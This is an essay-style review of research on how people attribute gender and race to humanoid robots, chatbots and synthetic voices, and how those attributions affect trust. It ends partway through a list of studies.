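# Gender, race and voice in robot design: should humanlike robots be androgynous or culturally specific?

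## What does it mean for a robot to have a gender or a race?

Ameca is a humanoid robot that Engineered Arts, a company in Cornwall, England, unveiled in December 2021. The company makes entertainment robots for science centres, theme parks and businesses. It built Ameca mainly to be expressive, and 27 of the robot's 32 actuators move its face. A robot like this needs a face, a skin colour, a name and, if it is going to talk, a voice, and people infer one another's gender and race from all of these. The company's founder, Will Jackson, told Reuters that it had "tried to be gender-neutral, race neutral", and added "hence the grey faces", according to Global News' *Meet Ameca, the remarkable (and not at all creepy) human-like robot* (2021). In Robotics 24/7's *Ameca Humanoid Robot From Engineered Arts to Debut at CES 2022* (2021), the company's director of operations also described the robot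 as gender-neutral.

People gendered Ameca anyway. A month after the unveiling, Tangermann reported in *That Robot With the Super Creepy Facial Expressions Is Back, and Yikes* that Ameca was a "she" according to its owners. Var Group's *Ameca*, an event host's profile of the robot, uses the words "genderless and raceless" in a sentence that begins with "Her gray skin".

People disagree about whether designers should attempt this sort of neutrality. Some want humanlike robots to have no recognisable gender or race, to avoid repeating old ideas about who serves whom in machines that take orders. Others would build robots for a particular culture, with looks, speech and manners that local people recognise, partly because they suspect that supposedly neutral robots end up male and white. There is also a case for matching the robot to its user, or letting the user choose. Some researchers doubt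 that people see much race in robots. Christoph Bartneck, who ran some of the experiments on the question at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, warns against sensationalism in Scientific American's *Do robots have a race problem?*: "Nobody cares about the color of your washing machine."

Here, a *social robot* is a robot designed to interact with people through speech, gesture or expression. A *humanoid robot* has a body or face that resembles a human one to some degree. Paro, a robot seal, is social but not humanoid. Nao and Pepper, two white robots widely used in experiments, are both social and humanoid. Some of the evidence comes from virtual humanoids on a screen, and some from voice assistants such as Alexa, which have a voice and a name but no humanlike body.

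### Encoding and decoding

In *Robot's Gendering Trouble*, a review of 35 papers on humanoid robots, Perugia and Lisy (2022) divide the gendering of a robot into two steps. In *gender encoding*, the designer gives the robot gender cues, features such as pitch, hair, body shape or a name from which people infer gender. In *gender decoding*, the user attributes a gender to the robot. Encoding is optional, since a designer can pick a body with few human features or leave off the hair. Decoding seems to be spontaneous, and it happens whether or not the designer encoded a gender. Perugia and Lisy give the example of the Roomba, a vacuum cleaner to which people have attributed gender.

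For humanoids, part of the explanation is that a human shape is already a gender cue. *Designing Robot Identity* (2024) compared a robot in masculine clothes, in feminine clothes and in no clothes (the "neutral" version), as a hotel receptionist and as a medical professional. Participants' femininity ratings did not differ significantly between the unclothed robot and the femininely dressed one, either as a receptionist (p = .886) or as a medical professional (p = .603). This does not prove that the two looked equally feminine, but when participants had to choose the most feminine robot, they were as likely to pick the unclothed one as the femininely dressed one. Many mentioned the unclothed robot's silhouette, and one said it "has curves compared to the other two".

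Another part is the *masculine default*, the tendency to take a robot for male unless something marks it as female. *Gender and Robots* (2022), a literature review, describes an experiment by Jung and colleagues in which 144 undergraduates judged a robot to be female when it wore pink earmuffs, male when it wore no accessories, and more male still when it wore a man's hat. Jung and colleagues concluded that people see robots as male by default. The reviewer objects that they tested only one robot, which may just look male. This is a fair objection to the experiment, but it weakens the general idea less, because De Cet (2026), in *Robot Voices Matter More Than You Think*, cites a 2025 study by Han and colleagues in which users overwhelmingly took chatbots without gender cues to be male, and a chatbot has no body to look male. De Cet attributes the default to several things, including grammar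 (Italian uses the masculine when in doubt) and a long line of film robots, from C-3PO to the Terminator, with male names, voices or roles.

De Cet also cites Aşkın and colleagues, who found that stereotypically gendered tasks led people to assign a gender to an otherwise gender-neutral robot.

The gender theorist Søraa, whom Perugia and Lisy discuss, concludes that a humanoid robot cannot be genderless. Perugia and Lisy add that designers and users both work from an idea of the human that already includes gender. Søraa's conclusion may be too strong, since people are at least willing to call some humanoids neutral. *The Shape of Our Bias*, a survey of perceived gender in existing humanoids, found that participants saw the vast majority as neutral or masculine.

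People can also attribute a race to a robot when its designers did not intend one. A *racial cue* is a feature from which people infer race, such as surface colour, facial shape, hair, accent or name. In *Robotics has a race problem*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2019) adds the robot's role, since people may infer race from work done mostly by members of one group. Engineers may well choose white plastic because it looks futuristic, without thinking about race, but Sparrow argues that their intentions do not determine how other people see the robot.

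### Can a robot have a race?

Sparrow makes a bolder claim than that people see race in robots. He argues that some robots really have one.

The argument rests on the social-constructionist account of race. On this account, racial categories do not match the genetic patterns that researchers find among people whose ancestors came from particular regions, and both the list of races and the rules for belonging to them change with place and time. The one thing that all members of a race share is that people treat them as members. People whom others identify as Black, for example, come to have real experiences in common because of that identification. So race exists wherever people recognise it and act on the recognition. If people identify a robot as White, Black or Asian, and this shapes their behaviour around it in something like the way that race shapes relations between human beings, then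 the robot has a race. Sparrow requires only that most people who encounter the robot respond to it in line with a racial schema, that is, the local set of racial categories and expectations.

Sparrow (2019), in *Do robots have race?*, responds to the seemingly decisive objection that robots cannot have a race because they have no genes, parents or grandparents. Sparrow replies that this objection assumes race is something in the body, whereas anthropologists and social theorists now largely treat it as a relation between people. The reply is only as strong as this constructionist account of race. Anyone who accepts the account for human beings cannot consistently deny that robots have a race because they lack ancestry, but someone who thinks descent is part of being Black will not be persuaded.

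The objection from lived experience is harder to answer, and Sparrow concedes much of it. Unless robots become sentient, they will not know what racism is like or have a life history shaped by racial politics. He argues that robots can lack these aspects of race and still have others. Roboticists call a robot's metal leg a leg, though they know exactly how it differs from a human one, and if a robot's race is a metaphor, it is no more of one than the leg. He also thinks a robot's race would have effects. If two otherwise identical robots that learn from experience, one white and one black, were placed in a society divided between Whites and Blacks, and people treated them differently, the robots should eventually behave differently.

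Sparrow's argument about today's robots depends on other people's classification being enough to give a robot a race, but he doesn't quite say so in the definition he starts from. He describes race as involving both other people identifying someone as a member of a group and that person identifying with the group. Today's robots meet only the first condition, though he suggests that sophisticated learning robots might one day "recognise and affirm" a racial identity.

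A designer may not need to settle whether a robot can literally have a race. Even if its race is only metaphorical, knowing which racial category people place it in should help to predict how they will treat it. The term *racialised robot* is useful here because it leaves that question open, meaning only a robot that people place in a human racial category because of its colour, features, speech or role.

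The empirical premise that people respond to robots in racial terms matters more and is less certain. Scientific American quotes Sparrow as conceding that the scientific literature "doesn't speak with one voice" on the question. If people do respond this way, designers face what he calls a dilemma between robots that are nearly all White and robots that look like Black or Brown servants. He and Bartneck disagree less than the remark about washing machines suggests, since Sparrow also wrote that people do not attribute race to their toasters or washing machines. They differ over how similar a humanoid robot seems to such appliances to the people who meet it.

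### Sex and gender

Philosophers of robotics have made a parallel argument about sex. Writers who separate sex from gender usually treat sex as biological, defined by the body and its role in reproduction, and gender as a social role that varies between societies. By that distinction, it seems clear that a robot could be masculine or feminine, because those words describe how it looks, talks and moves, but could never be male or female.

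Infants and infertile adults have a sex, so an individual does not need to be able to reproduce to have one. Being an artefact does not by itself rule out having a sex either, if people are happy to say that robots have eyes and hands. There is also a constructionist account of sex. Perugia and Lisy draw on the philosopher Judith Butler, who argued that sex is as much a social construction as gender, and that gender is something people do, through repeated acts, more than something they have. In ordinary life people sort one another into male and female by looks, voice and manner, without checking chromosomes. If being male just is being acknowledged as male by others, then a robot that people acknowledge as male is male, in the same way that Sparrow's robots get their race.

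Even someone who insists that sex belongs to the body could reach this conclusion. If having a sex means having a body that others would recognise as sexed on sight, then a sex robot with genitals would have a sex, and a bare plastic Nao probably would not.

The argument from lived experience here concerns self-identification, and it is stronger than it was for race. Many people hold that a person's own sense of being a man, a woman or neither determines which they are. A robot has no such sense. It may tell people that it is female, but only because a programmer wrote the line or because it learned to say so from its users. If having a sex requires a felt identity, no present robot has a sex. The constructionist can answer that this standard would also leave human infants without a sex, and would make sex in humans quite different from sex in other animals. Scholars of gender have not settled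 this question for people, so it would be odd to expect an answer for robots.

The experiments do not depend on whether a robot really has a gender or a race. Experimenters generally use "male" or "female" robot to mean one with masculine or feminine cues. Perugia and Lisy keep those words for convenience, but they would like researchers to study gendering as a process, something designers and users do, instead of treating gender as a fixed property of the machine.

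### Why stereotypes come with the category

A gender or race label on a robot matters mainly if it changes how people behave. Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass coined the term "media equation" for the idea that people treat computers, television and other media much as they treat real people, even without believing that the machine is a person. People look where a robot points, for example, and Sparrow thinks the media equation is especially compelling for machines with bodies. The idea also applies to gender. Mooshammer and Etzrodt (2022), in *Gender Ambiguity in Voice-Based Assistants*, cite 1997 work by Nass and colleagues as part of the evidence that gendered voices in technology can produce effects like those between people.

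National Geographic describes a more recent experiment in which people booked a flight or took a financial survey with help from voices of varying pitch. Listeners decided on a gender instantly. They were more likely to associate words such as "delicate" and "empathetic" with female-sounding voices, and they found male-sounding ones "dominant". They also gave a gender to a gender-neutral voice, though they could have said they were undecided.

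Social psychologists often describe stereotypes along two dimensions. *Warmth* is how friendly and well-meaning people take a group to be, and *competence* is how capable they take it to be. People may rate a group high on one and low on the other, so a stereotype can sound like a compliment and still keep members of the group out of jobs. "Empathetic" clearly describes warmth, while "dominant" is closer to competence but not quite the same.

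Race can also divide along these lines. Scientific American reports a 2026 study in which He, Zhang and Barfield asked Americans to choose robots of different colours for different jobs and explain why. White and Asian participants who picked a robot with their own skin tone tended to say that it made them feel calm or they liked the colour. Black participants who picked dark robots said that these looked stronger or more useful. The researchers suggest that cultural narratives have removed the association between darker skin and warmth, so these participants cited competence instead. The participants' reasons would also fit other interpretations.

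### Neutral, ambiguous, nonbinary, local, personal

De Cet systematically reviewed research on voices and found that researchers commonly use six labels for voices that are neither clearly masculine nor clearly feminine, often treating the labels as interchangeable. Three of the ideas behind these labels need to be separated. A *gender-ambiguous* or *androgynous* voice or body blends masculine and feminine cues so that neither category clearly fits. A *gender-neutral* one is supposed to lack such cues, as Ameca's face was. *Nonbinary* refers to an identity, and a nonbinary voice represents people whose gender is neither simply male nor female.

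De Cet prefers the term "ambiguous", arguing that nobody can in practice remove every gender cue from a talking machine, because listeners bring binary expectations and respond to the words as well as the sound. Making a voice's pitch ambiguous does not by itself represent anyone's identity, and De Cet found that ambiguous voices could draw more critical responses from nonbinary listeners.

*Culturally specific design* gives a robot the appearance, speech or manners of a particular cultural or ethnic group. For example, researchers at United Arab Emirates University built Ibn Sina, an Arabic-speaking robot with olive skin, a turban and a long grey beard, named after an 11th-century Muslim philosopher. *Personalisation* fits a robot's presentation to a particular user or group, and either the maker or the user may choose that presentation. An extreme case is UBTech's full-size humanoid, the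 U1. Ulanoff (2026), in *UBTech just introduced its first full-size Ultra-Bionic humanoid robot*, reports that buyers might eventually get one that looks like a lost loved one, which would need to have that person's apparent gender and race. *Matching* is personalisation in which the robot shares the user's own gender, ethnicity, accent or dialect.

A robot can be culturally specific without being personalised to its user. Ibn Sina, for example, looks and sounds the same to a visitor from Norway as to a student in the Emirates. A robot can also be personalised without belonging to any culture, as it would be if a user asked for a grey robot with an ambiguous voice.

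De Cet interviewed Swedish and Italian participants about the voices they would want robots to have. The Swedes disliked female voices for cleaning robots because of the stereotype, and some of them asked for a gender-neutral voice. The Italians described female voices as kinder and more pleasant for robots that assist people. If preferences vary like this between countries, a gender-neutral robot could itself be culturally specific.

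## What makes people see a robot as male, female or racialised?

### Voice

Researchers who want a robot to seem male or female usually change its voice. De Cet notes that voice was the main cue in 78% of the studies in Perugia and Lisy's review. In one experiment, 63 people each spent 45 to 50 minutes with a social robot that had few visual gender cues. Without being prompted, 36 of them gave it a gender, mainly because of its voice. The other 27 attributed mental capacities to the robot without giving it a gender.

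The most familiar vocal cue is pitch. It depends mainly on *fundamental frequency*, the number of times per second that the vocal folds vibrate, measured in hertz (Hz). Boys' larynxes grow more than girls' at puberty, and men's vocal folds are about 16 mm long, compared with 10 mm in women. Longer folds vibrate more slowly. *Spontaneous Voice Gender Imitation Abilities in Adult Speakers* gives typical values of about 120 Hz for men and 200 Hz for women.

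Pitch varies a lot around these averages. In the recordings for *Assessment of Two Audio-Recording Methods for Remote Collection of Vocal Biomarkers*, women reading aloud averaged 189 Hz and men 123 Hz, a gap of 66 Hz, but in phone interviews the gap was only 38 Hz. Non-binary readers averaged 157 Hz, almost exactly halfway between the men and the women. But their standard deviation was 51 Hz, nearly twice that of either other group, so the average doesn't describe a typical non-binary voice.

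Resonance also affects whether a voice sounds male or female, so a man and a woman who hum the same note still sound different. The throat and mouth form a tube that strengthens some frequencies, called *formants*, and weakens others. Formants give a voice much of its timbre. The tube is about 18 cm long in men and 15 cm in women. As a rough model, a plain tube closed at one end has resonances spaced *c*/2*L* apart, where *c* is the speed of sound and *L* is the tube's length. If *c* is 350 metres per second, the spacing is about 970 Hz for the longer tube and 1,170 Hz for the shorter one.

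Children's voices can be used to test the effect of resonance, because boys and girls do not differ in fundamental frequency before puberty, yet adults can usually tell them apart. In *Effect of Formant Frequency Spacing on Perceived Gender in Pre-Pubertal Children's Voices*, Cartei and Reby (2013) altered the formant spacing in the voices of two boys and two girls aged eight. Adults' judgements moved gradually between male and female as the spacing changed. Whispers have no fundamental frequency because the vocal folds don't vibrate, and the second formant then becomes a key predictor of the gender listeners hear, according to the review *Voice gender diversity*. In ordinary speech, fundamental frequency is the strongest predictor across studies. The evidence on formants is more mixed, and one study found no effect.

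Listeners also respond to *intonation*, the way pitch changes as someone speaks. In *Gender identity is indexed and perceived in speech*, listeners compared pairs of speakers saying the same short word. Both the pitch of a vowel and the change in pitch between the two syllables affected how masculine a speaker sounded. The length of the word made no significant difference.

In the first of the three studies in *Designing Robot Identity*, Nathaniel Dennler and colleagues tested whether changing the pitch of a synthetic voice could make it sound more male or female. They took six adult American voices from Amazon's text-to-speech service and shifted each by up to three semitones up or down. A semitone is a step of about 6%, so raising a 120 Hz voice by three semitones brings it to about 143 Hz. They then asked 65 people how masculine or feminine the voices sounded, without saying that the voices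 were for a robot.

Shifting the pitch significantly changed the perceived gender of only one voice, Kendra. On a scale from −3 (masculine) to +3 (feminine), Kendra averaged −0.97 between 116 and 128 Hz, 0.75 between 128 and 143 Hz, and 2.27 between 143 and 164 Hz. The small size of the shifts may partly explain why the other five voices didn't change significantly, since the typical pitch gap between men and women is nearly nine semitones. But it can't explain why listeners heard different genders in voices with the same pitch. At about 125 Hz, they heard Kendra, Joey and Matthew as masculine, Joanna and Kimberly as ambiguous, and Salli as feminine. Kendra also sounded clearly feminine at frequencies well below the average for women. A designer therefore can't make a voice gender-ambiguous just by choosing a middle frequency.

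### Body, face and clothes

For *ROBO-GAP dataset*, Perugia, Guidi and colleagues (2022) collected ratings of all 251 robots in ABOT, a database of pictures of existing robots with some humanlike features. Each of the 153 participants rated one of five groups of 50 or 51 robots for masculinity, femininity, gender neutrality and age, and at least 25 people rated each robot. The average ratings were very reliable, from about .90 for neutrality to .95 for femininity, where 1 would be perfect.

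*The Shape of Our Bias* used these ratings to show that most existing humanoids look masculine or neutral. It also found that legs, a torso and other parts of the body's basic structure were associated with masculinity, while surface features such as eyelashes and clothing were associated with femininity. How humanlike a robot looked was crucial to whether people put it in a social category at all.

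This fits the masculine default. But the participants were rating robots that companies and laboratories had already built, so the ratings partly reflect designers' habits. If designers tend to add eyelashes only when they have also made the rest of the robot feminine, we can't tell from the ratings how much the eyelashes contribute.

Roesler, Heuring and Onnasch (2023), in *(Hu)man-Like Robots*, controlled the pictures more closely, choosing 15 ABOT robots without obvious gender markers such as hairstyles or make-up and turning the pictures grey and white. They showed them to 82 German and English speakers. On a scale from 0 (male) to 100 (female), the least humanlike robots averaged 48, the middle group 45 and the most humanlike 34. Participants rated all five of the most humanlike robots as significantly male and none of the 15 as significantly female. One of the robots, eNuvo, was found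 feminine by ROBO-GAP participants, who saw its original metallic pink picture, but male by Roesler's participants, who saw it in grey. Colour is the obvious explanation, although the two studies also used different people and different scales.

How people rate a robot's gender may depend a lot on the scale. Several robots that Roesler's participants placed towards the male end were rated neutral in ROBO-GAP, which had a separate rating for neutrality. Roesler and colleagues suspect the main reason is that their own scale had only male and female ends.

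In *Exploring Gender-Expansive Categorization Options for Robots* (Seaborn, Pennefather and Kotani, 2022), 55 Americans could place each of four robots on a masculine–feminine scale, say that it had a "robotic" gender, or say that it had none. For Cody, an industrial robot, 31 chose a robotic gender and only 19 used the scale. For Diego-san, a childlike humanoid with no gender markers, 52 used the scale, and they placed it firmly at the masculine end. People therefore seem more likely to apply human gender categories to a more humanlike robot, but they don't necessarily see it as masculine. Forty-two people placed Bandit, a fairly simple humanoid, on the scale, and their average rating was almost exactly neutral.

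People can also see robots without a human shape as gendered, but the evidence is weaker. *Exploring Human's Gender Perception and Bias toward Non-Humanoid Robots* (Ramezani and Sanchez-Lopez, 2023) reports a pilot study in which 30 people rated robots from 1 (feminine) to 5 (masculine). Spot, a four-legged robot, averaged 3.72, a drone 3.2, and Mini-Cheetah, a smaller four-legged robot, 3.08. The paper describes Mini-Cheetah as more feminine, but this is true only in comparison with Spot, since 3.08 is close to neutral. Some participants joked or brushed the question off, which suggests that they didn't find it natural to ask about a drone's gender.

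A human shape doesn't always look masculine either. Quori, the robot that Dennler and colleagues dressed as a receptionist and as a medical professional, already looked feminine without clothes, and its proportions may explain why it departs from the ROBO-GAP pattern. People in different countries might also read the same proportions differently, and all the ROBO-GAP participants were Italian. *She's Electric* (Trovato, Lucho and Paredes, 2018) is a study of robot body proportions designed to compare cultures, with 56 Japanese and 54 Peruvian participants. It included only 27 people from the rest of Asia and 21 from other Western countries, so it is better suited to comparing Japan with Peru than East with West.

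Hair alone can make a robot seem more masculine or feminine. Dennler and colleagues summarise an experiment in which Eyssel and Hegel changed only the hair length in pictures of a robot named Flobi.

Dennler and colleagues sewed a masculine and a feminine version of each outfit. The masculine versions had padded shoulders, pointed collars and a tie, and the feminine ones had narrower shoulders, rounded collars and a soft bow. Of 93 participants, 86 picked the robot in masculine clothes as the most masculine of three, for both jobs. But the robots' faces also differed. The feminine robot had larger eyes, thinner eyebrows and reddish lips, while the masculine robot had smaller eyes, thicker eyebrows and grey lips. The faces may therefore explain part of the result.

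In the third study, Dennler and colleagues tested voice and appearance together. They made 90-second videos of Quori changing a hotel booking or giving a patient some routine medical tests. They combined three versions of the Kendra voice (masculine, ambiguous and feminine) with three appearances (masculine, feminine and unclothed), and 273 people each watched one video of each job. Voice had by far the larger effect. After setting aside the variation due to the other factors, it accounted for about 25% of the variation in femininity ratings in the medical video and 35% in the hotel video. Appearance had a significant overall effect only on femininity ratings in the medical video, although the same outfits had clearly changed the robot's perceived gender in silent pictures.

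Clothing mattered more when the voice was ambiguous. In the medical video, a clothed robot seemed more masculine and less feminine than an unclothed one, while in the hotel video it seemed less masculine. This analysis pooled the masculine and feminine outfits, so the style of the clothes can't be the whole explanation. A uniform probably makes the job more vivid, so people draw on their beliefs about who does it. The effects were small, explaining around 4 or 5% of the variation.

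None of this significantly affected how warm, competent or discomforting people found the robot. People can hear a robot as female without applying the rest of the stereotype to it.

### Names, grammar and jobs

A name ought to be a strong cue, since most names belong mainly to one gender. Seaborn and colleagues cite a classic experiment in which adults responded to the same infant in stereotyped ways depending on the gender the experimenters had given it. Experimenters usually change a robot's name and voice together, so the effect of the name alone is harder to judge. One small piece of evidence suggests that other cues can override it. The review *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (2025) covers a study by Abdollahi and colleagues, which found that some people with dementia used feminine pronouns for a robot named Ryan because of its face and voice.

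Many languages also give the word "robot" a grammatical gender, but the gender of the noun made almost no difference to how German speakers rated robots in a study by Roesler and colleagues. They showed 111 Germans four neutral-looking robots and referred to them with a masculine, feminine or neuter noun. Ratings averaged between 42 and 44 out of 100 in all three groups. Their first study had found no significant difference between English speakers and German speakers, whose word for "robot" is masculine, but it had used the neuter phrase "robotic system" instead.

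Roesler and colleagues also asked participants to name the robots. Male names made up 7.9% of names when the noun was masculine, 5.4% when it was feminine and 4.1% when it was neuter, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = .055). Functional names such as "helper" were significantly more common with the neuter noun than with the masculine. They conclude that masculine grammar tends to reinforce the perception of neutral robots as male. The names partly support this, but an effect that appears in only one of the two measures is probably small.

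A robot's job and the topic of conversation can make people see it as more male or more female. In *A Cracked Mirror* (Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, 2026), one participant chatted by text with an AI model that the researchers had instructed to be very feminine, but rated it slightly masculine. The participant said its knowledge of mixed martial arts made it sound "like my husband or brother". When the researchers told models to sound masculine, people found them more masculine in conversations about sport than about relationships.

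### The masculine default

Text chatbots are the best test of the masculine default, since they have no body or voice that could explain it. In 2025, Han and colleagues found the default in chatbots without gender cues, using both explicit measures, which ask about gender directly, and implicit ones, which do not. A chatbot's apparent occupation could weaken the default.

*Perceived Gender of ChatGPT* (Wong and Kim, 2023) reports five experiments with 1,552 people, who were more likely to see ChatGPT as male than female. This held whether they used a rating scale or gave it a name, and whether or not they had first seen it provide information or summarise a text. The result reversed when the researchers highlighted abilities that people associate with women. This suggests that the default is more like a first guess than a fixed belief about machines.

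Fadaei and colleagues tested whether an AI could avoid seeming male or female in text. In October 2026, 1,060 Americans each had five three-minute text chats with one of three language models. The researchers told the model how masculine or feminine to be, and participants then rated it from 0 (very masculine) to 6 (very feminine). Models told to be "neither masculine nor feminine" averaged 2.73, slightly on the masculine side of the midpoint, 3. This is a much weaker lean than the one Han and colleagues found. It's hard to know whether people read neutral text as masculine or the models wrote slightly masculine text despite the instruction.

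In the chatbot study, women rated these supposedly neutral models as slightly more masculine than men did (p = .047). Similarly, in ROBO-GAP, men gave humanoid robots higher femininity ratings than women did. A robot's perceived gender therefore depends partly on the viewer's gender.

One explanation for the male default is that people associate technology with men, partly because men build more of it. Another is that people tend to see ambiguous human figures as male too. *Man, You Might Look Like a Woman* describes many experiments in which participants tended to see ambiguous faces, bodies, hands and even walking figures made only of dots as male. People may therefore see a humanoid robot without clear gender cues as male for reasons that have little to do with robots. Both explanations could be true, and the chatbot experiments don't separate them.

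The male default is also limited. People often give a robot no gender when they have that option, though they rarely make it female without a reason. When Roesler's German participants could name the four neutral-looking robots however they liked, about half of the names were functional and another 29% were nicknames such as "fiffy". Only 17% were male and 4% were female, so participants who chose a gendered name chose a male one about four times as often as a female one.

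Seeing a chatbot as male may not much affect how people treat it. *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026) notes that gender stereotypes often fail to appear when the cues are weak, as in conversations with text-only chatbots. A humanoid robot with a voice gives people many more cues.

### Race and nationality without skin colour

Grey skin like Ameca's removes one racial cue, but people also guess ancestry from the shapes of the eyes, nose and lips. This is clearest with robots that copy a particular person. Geminoid reproduces the skin, hair and clothes of its Japanese creator, Hiroshi Ishiguro, so closely that people may not be able to tell the two apart. Anyone who mistakes the robot for Ishiguro will presumably take it to be Japanese, and might still do so if it were grey. Most humanoids have much simpler faces, which provide fewer of these cues. Experiments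 that change only a robot's colour can't show how much these other features matter.

Sparrow suggests that a robot's job could also act as a racial cue if people associate that job with a particular group. The effect of jobs on perceived gender makes this plausible but doesn't prove it, since people may be readier to guess a machine's gender than its race.

The evidence about voices is more direct. An *accent* is a way of pronouncing a language, and a *dialect* also has its own vocabulary and grammar. Listeners can learn from both where a speaker comes from and which group they belong to. According to *A Cross Community Agenda for Speech AI* (2026), which cites work by Holliday, listeners readily assign a race and a region as well as a gender to synthetic voices, and these guesses affect how credible, warm and competent they find the voice. One of Dennler's listeners, who had not been asked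 about nationality or education, wrote that Kendra at 131 Hz sounded like a robot "programmed to sound like an average American educated male".

Listeners do not always hear the race that a designer intended. *Creating an African American-Sounding TTS* (2024) describes a synthetic voice meant to sound African American and professional. Its developers trained it on speech that followed standard written English and tested it on sentences with standard words and grammar. African American listeners recognised the voice as African American. A general audience attributed it to a White woman, although they had no difficulty categorising a White voice correctly.

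The researchers think the general audience was listening for a dialect and, when the expected words and grammar were missing, missed the cues that remained in the pronunciation. If so, standard, professional English is itself a racial cue, and some people hear it as White unless another cue suggests otherwise, much as they take an unmarked robot for male. But African American listeners may also be better at recognising the accent because they hear it more often, which would not require prejudice in the general audience. The researchers answer only "Possibly" to the question of whether misconceptions and prejudices affected the results.

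They thought they could make the voice easier for the general audience to identify by adding the pronunciations and colloquialisms those listeners seemed to expect, but that doing so would raise serious ethical concerns. Their focus groups had made it clear that African Americans would not welcome such a voice as a representation of themselves.

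## Does a robot's gender change how far people trust it?

Researchers use the word "trust" for several things. Some ask people how reliable or competent a robot seems. Others ask whether people would follow its advice, or observe whether they do. Others measure acceptance, usually by asking people whether they would use the robot. These measures can give different results, since someone might think a security robot is very reliable and still not want it in the house.

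Psychologists also distinguish *cognitive trust*, which is based on a judgement of someone's ability, from *affective trust*, which is based more on feeling. In an experiment described in *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025), 80 people worked with a robot that was either more or less competent and either more or less attentive. Participants rated the more competent robot higher for competence (7.0 against 5.5) and the more attentive one higher for warmth (6.8 against 3.4). One participant said, "Once it got it wrong, I lost all confidence in it". Because stereotypes associate women with warmth and men with competence, a feminine robot could gain affective trust but lose cognitive trust, and a researcher who averaged the two might find no effect.

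### Where the claim came from

The claim that gender affects trust in machines predates most social robots. Nass, Moon and Green (1997) had 40 people use talking computers whose only gender cue was the voice. They tested for three gender stereotypes and found all three, including one about expertise. After lessons from a male-voiced and a female-voiced computer, participants rated the female-voiced one as more knowledgeable about love and relationships and the male-voiced one as more knowledgeable about computers. Nass and colleagues concluded that the tendency to stereotype by gender is "extremely powerful", since it extends even to machines.

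A more recent version of the experiment, *Voice accentedness, but not gender, affects social responses to a computer tutor* (Jones and Zellou, 2024), did not find this. An app called TutorBot gave 85 American students lessons on the same two topics, using a male voice for one and a female voice for the other. The voice's gender had no significant effect on how well the students remembered the facts, or on how competent, knowledgeable, helpful or likeable they found the app.

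The students probably noticed the voices' gender, because the two American voices were Amazon's Salli and Matthew, which Dennler's listeners had heard as feminine and masculine even at the same pitch. The experiment was also sensitive enough to show that students rated Spanish-accented voices as less competent than American ones (p = .02). But the stereotype is about particular voices on particular topics, and there the competence ratings leaned slightly in the stereotyped direction (p = .11). Jones and Zellou therefore haven't ruled out a small effect, though their result is hard to reconcile with an extremely powerful one.

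Eyssel and Hegel's 2012 experiment tested whether a robot's appearance prompts gender stereotypes. Sixty students, half of them women, saw pictures of two versions of the robot Flobi's head, which differed in hair and lips, according to Pacific Standard's *Sex Stereotypes and the Single Robot*. They rated the heads on 24 traits, half of which concerned *agency*, such as "assertive" and "dominant". They saw the short-haired robot as more agentic and the long-haired one as more *communal*, or warm and caring, according to the abstract in Mind Hacks' *sexism affects robots* (2012). They also thought each robot suited the tasks people associate with its gender. The experiment measured perceived traits and suitability for tasks rather than trust, though people often cite it in discussions of trust.

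Tay, Park and colleagues (2013), in *When Stereotypes Meet Robots*, had 40 students in Singapore meet a physical security robot, which an operator controlled from behind a one-way mirror. The robot alerted them to a suspicious stranger on the security cameras, offered to lock a door and warned them that someone had left a kettle on. It looked and moved the same for everyone, but half the students met it as "John", with a male voice, and half as "Joan", with a female voice.

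On seven-point scales, the students rated John as more useful than Joan (5.79 against 5.09) and were more willing to use him (5.75 against 5.05). The robot's gender accounted for about 15% of the variation in usefulness and 10% in willingness, which are fairly large effects. The gap in usefulness is about 0.8 standard deviations, but with only 20 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.5, so the true effect could be anywhere from small to very large.

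The only job was security, so the students might have preferred John for any job. Tay, Jung and Park (2014) dealt with this problem in a follow-up that added a healthcare robot and varied whether the robot seemed introverted or extroverted. *Understanding the effect of role gender and personality stereotypes on user acceptance*, the thesis behind the paper, describes an earlier survey of 198 people about which genders and personalities they expected in each role. The 164 participants in the experiment preferred robots that matched these expectations, and matching the personality to the job mattered more than matching the gender.

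This study is the best-known evidence for matching a robot's gender to its job, but it is weaker evidence about trust than its reputation suggests. According to Perugia and Lisy's summary, the robot's gender did not affect perceived trust or acceptance. Matching mainly affected participants' feelings about the robot, which were more positive for a female healthcare robot and a male security robot.

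### The role-fit hypothesis

The *role-fit hypothesis* is that people prefer a robot whose gender fits the stereotype for its job. Tay and colleagues suggest that people recognise the robot's gender, use the stereotype to judge which tasks would suit it, and then evaluate the robot by how well it suits the task it has. Neuteboom and de Graaf (2021), in *Cobbler Stick With Your Reads*, connect this to earlier findings that people think a robot is better suited to a job when its appearance matches its purpose. Another possible explanation is *perceptual fluency*. A robot that looks and behaves as people expect is easier to understand and predict, and people like things that are easy to understand.

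The hypothesis predicts that the effect of a robot's gender on trust depends on the robot's job, which is called an *interaction* between gender and job. It doesn't predict a *main effect* of gender, in which people trust male robots more than female ones in general, or the reverse. If people preferred male security robots and female nursing robots by the same amount, the average difference between male and female robots across the two jobs would be zero.

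The review by Perugia and Lisy is the main evidence that a robot's gender has little effect on how people judge it. The papers they reviewed had 3,902 participants and 132 outcome measures in total. The robot's gender had a main effect on only 22 of the measures, or 17%. It had no main effect on any of the 15 measures of likability, the 10 of competence or the 8 of acceptance.

Even if gender made no difference, about 7 of the 132 results would be significant by chance, so some of the 22 effects are probably real. Most of them fit stereotypes. People saw feminine robots as more communal and masculine ones as more agentic, and thought each suited tasks associated with its gender. Perugia and Lisy conclude that gender seems "more harmful than useful as a design feature", because it encourages stereotyping without improving the interaction.

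The results for trust itself conflict. Bernotat and colleagues twice found that people had more cognitive and affective trust in a robot drawn with a narrow waist and shoulders than in one drawn with a masculine build. Law and colleagues found that people trusted male robots more in an experiment with 198 participants, but found no difference in a second experiment with 421. In an experiment by Powers and Kiesler, everyone said they would take health advice from a childlike robot with a male voice, but only half would take it from an adult-looking robot with a female voice.

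Donations are a better test of behaviour, although people may give money to a robot without trusting it. Siegel and colleagues had a robot ask 134 people for a donation, and men gave more when it had a female voice. In a study of 36 people, Makenova and colleagues also found that the female version collected more, but You and Lin found no difference among 64 people.

None of this quite tests role fit, because a preference for matching could cancel out in the averages. A few studies varied both the robot's gender and the job or subject:

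- Bryant and colleagues showed 150 people videos of Pepper. The robot's gender made no difference to how competent they thought it would be in various occupations, or to how much they trusted that competence.
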